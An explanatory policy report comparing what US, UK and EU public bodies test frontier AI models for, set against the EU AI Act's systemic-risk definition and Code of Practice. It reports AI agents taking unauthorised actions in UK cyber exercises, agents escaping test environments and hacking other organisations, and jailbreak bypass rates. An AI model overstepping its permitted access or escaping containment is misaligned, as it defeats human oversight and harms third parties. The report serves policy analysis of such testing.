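# Gaps between US and UK frontier model testing priorities and the EU AI Act's systemic risk categories

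## Who tests frontier models in the United States, Britain and the EU

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, governments have set up public bodies to test these models for dangers, often before their release. These bodies include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models.

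Between them, CAISI and UK AISI mainly test whether models could help someone build chemical or biological weapons or attack computer systems, and whether models could act outside human control. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act, considers a wider range of risks because the Act's term "systemic risk" also covers large-scale damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

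### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do) or its safeguards (what its developer can stop it from doing).

In a capability test, evaluators give the model a task and record whether it succeeds. UK AISI does this in a controlled setting with cybersecurity tasks of different lengths, and estimates how long a task each model can finish without human help. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises this result, saying that the length of task the best models can handle has been doubling over months rather than years.

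A propensity test examines what a model does without being told to. In late July 2026 UK AISI ran a series of cyber exercises with AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some agents reached real systems outside the exercise, though UK AISI found no resulting harm. The count is a poor measure of the models' skill. It also doesn't show how often they misbehave in ordinary use, because the agents were tested with internet access, credentials and reduced safeguards.

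Safeguards are the protections that a developer puts around a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators test safeguards by trying to get past them. A tester might ask how to make a toxin and, if the model refuses, keep disguising the request in new ways until the model answers or the tester gives up. The more effort this takes, the stronger the safeguard. UK AISI explained in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it employs specialists in this kind of attack, who work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weak points.

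A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. It may be able to write working attack code, never do so unasked, and still give the code to anyone who says it is for a classroom exercise. Safeguards can also make a model's abilities harder to test, because a model that refuses a task looks much like one that cannot do it. For that reason, developers may give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, an arrangement Digital Policy Alert described in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

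Even a careful capability test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned that evaluators can underestimate a system, and ruled out using the new institute's tests to designate any system as "safe".

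### Access by agreement: CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice, most recently to CAISSI in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It is a technical centre with no power to issue licences or fines. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

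CAISI can test unreleased American models because their developers agree to give it access. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that cover tests before and after release. CAISI does not need an agreement to test a model whose developer has published its weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because anyone can download and run it. In 2026 it assessed several such Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both of which are on NIST's list of CAISI's work.

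CAISI draws on the rest of the federal government for expertise on weapons. It chairs a taskforce that began in November 2024 with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Officials from those agencies can test models in classified settings, which few outside evaluators could do. The centre's budget is small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that even a much larger budget might not give the centre the authority its job requires.

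The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests leading models before and after release. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. According to its founding paper, it "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for decisions to release a model.

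Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this. Its access depends on the goodwill of the companies and of the White House, as a 17-day interruption in autumn 2026 showed.

Voluntary testing is a weak basis for public protection because developers can decline it. However, the institute says its close work with developers gives it privileged knowledge of how they build their models, and companies might share less if testing were compulsory. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).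 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, has defended voluntary testing but has not ruled out a law.

### Access by law: the AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, before the AI Act had become law, and the *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) took effect that February. The Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. Its tasks include developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models and investigating breaches of the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

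From 2 August 2025, providers of the most advanced models had to notify the Commission of those models and assess and reduce their systemic risks, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, meetings in which its staff and a provider go over the provider's risk work. These dialogues remain the office's "first tool of choice", the European Commission explained in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

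Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. An alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office, can prompt such a systemic risk investigation. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to test the model on its behalf.

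Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators try. On paper, this is well beyond anything CAISI or UK AISI can demand.

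Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission or experts it appointed must have carried out that evaluation, so a worrying result from UK or US testing could start an inquiry but could not by itself meet this condition.

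Under Article 101, a provider that ignores a measure the Commission requests, withholds access to a model or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided it has found an apparent infringement.

By early December 2026 the Commission had made only modest use of all this in its most prominent case. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) noted doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported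 that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

### Why the scope of a test matters

Legal power and testing experience therefore belong to different institutions. The Commission has been able to compel access only since August, and its safety unit is less than half the size of UK AISI's technical staff. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. The Commission says most of the leading organisations that test models for developers before release are outside the EU, and it plans to support a European evaluation capacity only in 2027.

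In the meantime, European officials have good reason to read what others find, and they already do. The Commission's cybersecurity plan cites UK AISI's measurements as evidence that AI was advancing quickly. The AI Office also receives test reports through the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from July 2025 that gives providers one way to meet their systemic-risk duties. Providers that have signed it must send the Office any available reports from external evaluators.

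A regulator that relies on another government's test learns only about the risks that government chose to test. The Commission can learn a good deal about hacking from UK AISI's cyber results, but nothing about whether the same model treats job applicants differently by ethnic origin or how well it could mislead voters in Polish. Officials may then mistake an untested risk for a low one. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, made a related point about CAISI's May 2026 agreements, in remarks reported by Cybersecurity Dive: "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them." A threat model is an account of who might cause what harm, and by what route. Lynch wanted CAISI to publish what it tests for as well as whom it tests with.

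The published US and EU priorities look different. NIST, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs the centre's national security evaluations to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The European Commission, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. UK AISI falls between the two. Its research areas include cyber misuse and AI autonomy, but also "human influence", the use of AI to sway people's views and reduce their autonomy.

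Lists like these are an uncertain guide to what evaluators test, because a body can name a risk without ever building a test for it, or find one while testing for something else. The questions are therefore whether the American, British and European lists of risks differ, and whether any difference shows in the tests that evaluators have run.

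## What EU law counts as a systemic risk

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for two purposes. In Article 51, it determines which models carry extra duties, and in Article 55, it determines which dangers their providers must deal with. Both articles depend on the definition in Article 3(65).

### The definition

To count as systemic, a risk must meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
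- It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which means it can spread from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

The definition doesn't rank the five kinds of harm. A model could pose a systemic risk by helping people make a nerve agent or by keeping an ethnic minority out of jobs across Europe.

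The link to high-impact capabilities is easier to show for some harms than for others. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Plausibly only the best models can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, but a much older and smaller model can rank job applicants unfairly. A provider can therefore argue that bias is a real problem but not one specific to high-impact capabilities. But employers will probably trust a more capable model with more decisions, and the same bias would then do more damage.

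The European Commission reads the definition more broadly than the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter. In its questions and answers on the Act, the Commission gave harmful discrimination and disinformation at scale as examples of systemic risk, alongside weapons and loss of control. It added that some models below the frontier may also pose systemic risks, for instance through their reach. In a statement published with the final text and reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts called the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

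Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, and makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. This seems especially true of fundamental rights, because the definition names them but sets a condition that many harms to rights may not meet. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

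### The examples in Recital 110

Recital 110 in the Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risk. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties.

Recital 110 begins with broad harms: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, and negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security. It also covers the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". A second list sets out risks that "international approaches" had already identified by 2024:

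- intentional misuse, and problems of control when a model departs from what people intend
- lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- the ability to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights
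- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, sector or community

Recital 110 lists bias and disinformation alongside weapons and hacking. It also includes a model's fairness, reliability, security and autonomy among the factors that influence systemic risk. Read alone, Article 3(65) and Recital 110 suggest that providers should test for discrimination much as they test for bioweapons.

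### Which models carry the duties

A model can enter the systemic-risk category under Article 51 in two ways. It qualifies if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria for designation include the model's number of users, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

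In practice, a model's classification depends mostly on the computing power used to train it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *Recital 111* gives the legislators' reasons: computing power was one of the relevant approximations of capability when the Act took effect, and a model's full range of abilities may become clear only after its release.

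A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model falls short of the frontier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models, the extra duties end once the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Releasing the model as open source does not exempt the provider.

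The threshold may soon cover far more models than the drafters of the Code had in mind. They wrote the Safety and Security chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but in their statement they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 within a few years. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold outdated and complained that the Commission's plan to simplify the Act left it unchanged, Euronews (2025) reported. The amending regulation the EU adopted in July 2026 didn't raise the threshold or change Articles 3(65) and 55. The Commission can still change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

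Computing power affects only which providers have duties, so a provider whose model is over the threshold must consider every systemic risk the model could pose.

### What Article 55 requires

Providers of these models have four duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
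- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

None of these duties is limited to weapons, hacking or loss of control. If a model posed a systemic risk to fundamental rights and its provider had never looked for it, the provider would seem to have breached Article 55. But the article doesn't specify which risks a provider should start with, how much evidence is enough or when a test is good enough. The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail until a European harmonised standard replaces it.

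### How the Code sorts risks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the duties into a procedure. Appendix 1 contains four lists that a signatory uses to decide which risks to assess.

Appendix 1.1 repeats the five types of risk from Article 3(65) and adds examples that signatories must draw on. These examples go well beyond Recital 110 and include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and information, democratic processes, public mental health, the environment, the welfare of non-human beings, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material.

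Appendix 1.2 describes what makes a risk systemic. It treats the three conditions in Article 3(65) as essential and adds six characteristics that contribute:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other risks or a chain reaction.
- It is hard or impossible to reverse.
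- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A biological attack fits this description very well. Hiring discrimination fits less well because it builds up through many ordinary decisions and needs no malicious actor, although it grows with a model's reach and can be hard to undo.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. The capabilities include offensive hacking and the ability to "cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The propensities include discriminatory bias, producing misinformation and resisting changes to the model's goals. Signatories have to consider these sources when they analyse a risk, but the appendix doesn't require a separate test for each one, so they don't have to run a bias benchmark just because discriminatory bias is listed.

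Appendix 1.4 contains the four specified systemic risks, a list that changed between drafts:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to design or acquire.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
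- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

As the Act requires, Samwald and colleagues took international approaches into account when choosing these four risks. Harmful manipulation is the only one defined partly by its effects on democracy and rights. According to the appendix, a model's ability to persuade and deceive could undermine both.

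### Two routes to an assessment

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must always identify the four specified risks as systemic, whatever it thinks of its own model. It assesses any other risk only if its own process leads it to conclude that the risk is systemic. That process has three steps:

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic, based on the five types in Appendix 1.1. It must take into account general research, what it knows about this model and similar ones, and past incidents.
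2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list, using Appendices 1.2 and 1.3.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that employers are likely to use to screen job applicants. Non-discrimination is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the provider should consider it when compiling its list of risks. It then finds that the model's bias could have a significant impact on the market and spread through hundreds of recruitment products. But earlier and weaker models show the same bias, so the provider concludes that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and stops assessing it. The provider cannot use the same reasoning to drop cyber offence, even though weaker models also write attack code.

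Several parts of the chapter limit this discretion. If the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories must interpret it in good faith, in light of the Act's definition and the likelihood and severity of harm. They also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are poor, which is arguably the case for many effects on rights. When compiling their list, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. If the AI Office published evidence that frontier models discriminate in new ways, signatories would have to consider it, but they would still make the decision themselves.

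The AI Office can see some of the reasoning, because Measure 7.3 requires signatories to describe in a report on each model how they identified systemic risks, and to justify their account of the risks they found. The measure doesn't expressly require them to explain why they rejected each of the other risks they considered. A provider could therefore describe its process in general terms, and the AI Office would have to ask why discrimination was excluded.

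### The tests that follow

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to run model evaluations for each risk they have identified as systemic. The evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing, which looks for behaviour that nobody predicted. Signatories can choose among methods such as question sets, practical tasks, attacks on the safeguards, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without the model's help. They must also gather evidence from outside the model, work out how the harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and monitor the model after release.

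Appendix 3 sets the standard for the evaluations. Results must be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Evaluators must draw out the model's capabilities, for instance through further training or better tools, at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it could. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The evaluation team needs relevant expertise, enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, at least 20 business days is appropriate for the evaluations. Independent external evaluators must usually test the model as well. Appendix 3 doesn't specify which languages the tests should use.

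These requirements apply to every identified risk, so discrimination would get the same quality of testing as bioweapons if a provider identified it as systemic. However, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define risk tiers only for the four specified risks. A tier is a measurable level of danger based mainly on the model's capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a known toxin. For any other risk, signatories may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This makes some sense, because discrimination is hard to describe in levels of capability, but it also gives providers more freedom to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

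Even for risks that are "always assessed", a provider can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate rather than start afresh with every model. It may also assess one of these risks, such as a radiological attack, and find it negligible.

Dropping a risk at the identification stage has larger consequences. Measure 3.2 then requires no evaluation of it, and the provider does not consider it when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The AI Office may also receive no test results on it from that provider. After release, signatories still have 15 days to report a serious incident in which their model led to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, but the harm has already happened by then.

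### The legal status of each concern

The table lists the binding definition, Recital 110 and the Code separately. "Covered" means that a concern falls within one of the five types of harm in Article 3(65) but isn't named there. A covered risk must also meet the definition's other conditions to be systemic.

| EU concern | Binding text: Article 3(65) | Recital 110 (not binding) | Status under the Code |
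|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons and accidents | Covered (health, safety, public security) | Named | Always assessed |
| Cyber offence | Covered (safety, public security) | Named | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Covered (safety) | Named | Always assessed |
| Harmful manipulation | Covered (rights, society as a whole) | Partly, as disinformation | Always assessed |
| Fundamental rights in general | Named | Named, as human rights | Assessed if identified |
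| Discrimination | Covered (rights) | Named | Assessed if identified |
| Privacy | Covered (rights) | Named | Assessed if identified |
| Freedom of expression and information | Covered (rights) | Not named | Assessed if identified |
| Democratic processes | Covered (society as a whole) | Named | Always assessed where the threat is harmful manipulation; otherwise if identified |
| Public health, including mental health | Named | Named, without mental health | Always assessed where the threat is CBRN; otherwise if identified |
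| Major accidents and critical infrastructure | Covered (safety, public security) | Named | Always assessed where one of the four specified risks is the cause; otherwise if identified |
| Illegal or hateful content, including child sexual abuse material | Covered (rights, society as a whole) | Partly, as illegal content | Assessed if identified |
| Economic security | Covered (society as a whole) | Named | Assessed if identified |
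| Environment and concentration of power | Covered (society as a whole) | Not named | Assessed if identified |

The Act's definition of systemic risk puts rights and democracy on the same footing as weapons, but the Code does not. Signatories to the Code must always assess risks from weapons, but they must assess discrimination only if they identify it as a systemic risk. They must also assess whether their model could manipulate voters on a large scale, but not whether it could mistakenly give voters wrong information about polling stations, unless they identify that as a systemic risk too. These differences are often missed, and the Commission's own announcement of August 2026 obscures them by naming threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks.

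The Act deals with discrimination more directly in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules apply to particular uses of AI rather than to the underlying model, and the July 2026 amendments postponed them for such uses until 2 December 2027. The same amendments banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, subject to certain conditions. The ban now provides a firmer legal basis for addressing those harms than the systemic-risk rules do.

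### Signatories and non-signatories

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list doesn't show how many of the 21 apply that chapter, which is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. Smaller developers on the list, such as Pleias and LINAGORA, may have no model that the chapter covers.

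Meta isn't on the list of signatories. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose models CAISI has tested, aren't on the list either.

A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show "alternative adequate means" of doing so. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code says the provider must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code and accounting for any gaps. It adds that the provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models so that the Commission can evaluate them.

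Refusing to sign the Code therefore doesn't shorten the list of risks a provider must consider. Article 55 applies directly to a non-signatory, without the Code's list of four priority risks, and the provider could in principle have to explain why it did no testing for discrimination. But if it relies on a comparison with the Code, its priorities will probably be much the same as the signatories'.

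Signing the Code does not fully protect a provider. The European Union noted in the July 2026 regulation that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so a provider that follows the Code doesn't automatically count as complying with the Act. The Commission could still find that a signatory had broken Article 55 by overlooking a serious risk to rights. It has less reason to look for such a breach, because it has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027.

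## The American government's case for testing national security risks

The US executive branch has decided what CAISI should test for, mainly through a statement Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued in June 2025 and the AI Action Plan the White House published the following month. A later administration could replace both without asking Congress.

### The June 2025 mandate

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the centre six tasks:

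- help to develop guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
- assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave)
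- develop test methods and run evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"

The focus on "demonstrable risks" is part of the second task. Lutnick didn't define "demonstrable", and he named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons only as examples. His examples don't include nuclear weapons or loss of control, which signatories of the EU Code must always assess, but the wording allows CAISI to test for both.

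Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), of Harvard Kennedy School, wrote the day after the announcement that Lutnick's language was "somewhat contradictory" because he promised both to uphold national security standards and to free innovators from standards. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

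Both readings have some support. The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its work on dangerous capabilities. But Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* notes that the centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had also talked in 2024 about watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. None of Lutnick's six tasks covers watermarking, and they focus much more on foreign competitors.

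### The AI Action Plan

The White House warned in its July 2025 plan that frontier models could soon pose new national security risks, including through cyberattacks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's section on federal evaluations of these risks.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* also gives three instructions about what AI systems say. NIST should remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Federal agencies should buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". CAISI should study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

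The first instruction was partly symbolic. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, pointed out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. The second instruction took effect more quickly, because President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on the day the plan came out.

The administration is therefore interested in the political content of AI systems, as a purchasing question when the government is the customer and as a security question when the model is Chinese. Neither instruction calls for CAISI to examine the political slant of an American model that the public uses.

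### Why the list is short

The American case rests on four arguments: the harms are severe, evaluators can measure them, the government has expertise that others lack, and official tests of speech would invite censorship. Officials have not set these out in one place, but most of the reasoning appears in their instructions and in the work of CAISI and its supporters.

The argument from severity became stronger in 2026. In September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier because of such abilities. Anyone can download GLM-5.3's weights, and the committees estimate that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars.

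Attackers often don't need to remove a model's safeguards to get past them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI separately found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. American models' abilities may soon be available to anyone, which is another reason to test those models early.

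The committees also described how hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks in autumn 2026, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Measurement is easiest in cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test that used 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Models had to turn each vulnerability into the most powerful attack they could, and CAISI scored the results against 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the available milestones and Mythos Preview reached 57%. Another evaluator using the same set-up should get similar scores, regardless of their politics.

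"Demonstrable" describes the published cyber tests better than the biological ones, because biological risks are harder to measure. CAISI recorded how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but did not assess whether the answers were accurate, so a model that gave long but useless instructions could look dangerous. CAISI is still working on ways to measure uplift, and NIST is taking comments on its draft guidance until February 2027.

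The argument from expertise is strongest for weapons, because officials from other agencies can help CAISI test models in classified settings. A university team can test a model for hiring bias without a security clearance, so a small government body has some reason to concentrate on tests that others cannot run. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan, and CAISI's budget is far below that.

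The fourth argument, suggested by Lutnick's remark about censorship, is that an official score for misinformation would require officials to decide which answers to disputed questions are true. Developers who wanted good relations with the government would then have a reason to train their models to give those answers.

The first three arguments justify testing for weapons and hacking risks first, but they don't show that other harms are too vague to test. CAISI itself has measured the political content of models' answers.

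### The test for Communist Party narratives

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Much of it covered ability, cost and security. R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (phrasing meant to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

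CAISI also tested the models for propaganda. It asked them what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described as "politically sensitive questions" and looked for Communist Party narratives in the answers. Each model's score was the average share of talking points from a list of party positions that its answers agreed with.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates were low, however. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In English, the gap was only two or three percentage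 points.

The American models may have received their scores because they picked up some party claims from their training data, or because the scoring sometimes counts an innocent answer as propaganda. Either way, a small difference between two models is weak evidence that one of them is censored.

CAISI repeated the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in December 2025. It used more questions and added Spanish and Arabic. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the September ones because the questions had changed, but they show that testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

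The administration can defend this test without giving up its objection to censorship. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, concluded that DeepSeek alters its results to match party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. On this view, CAISI is detecting a foreign government's censorship, not telling American companies what their models may say. The two House committees added a commercial concern in their November 2026 report, that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it.

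That defence justifies the choice of models, but officials still had to decide which claims were misleading. Political interests were also present. Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a statement that promotes American products as well as warning about security.

Even so, CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust its measurements. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, and said it had committed to the benchmarks in advance. CAISI also reported that publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 when the model was working as an agent. An agency that wanted only to disparage Chinese models would probably have left these findings out.

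### The end of published results

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models have changed in subject since 2025.

| Published | Model | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capabilities, cost, security, adoption, party narratives |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capabilities, adoption, party narratives |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capabilities, cost |
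| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capabilities, agent security, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (jointly with UK AISI) | Cyber capabilities |
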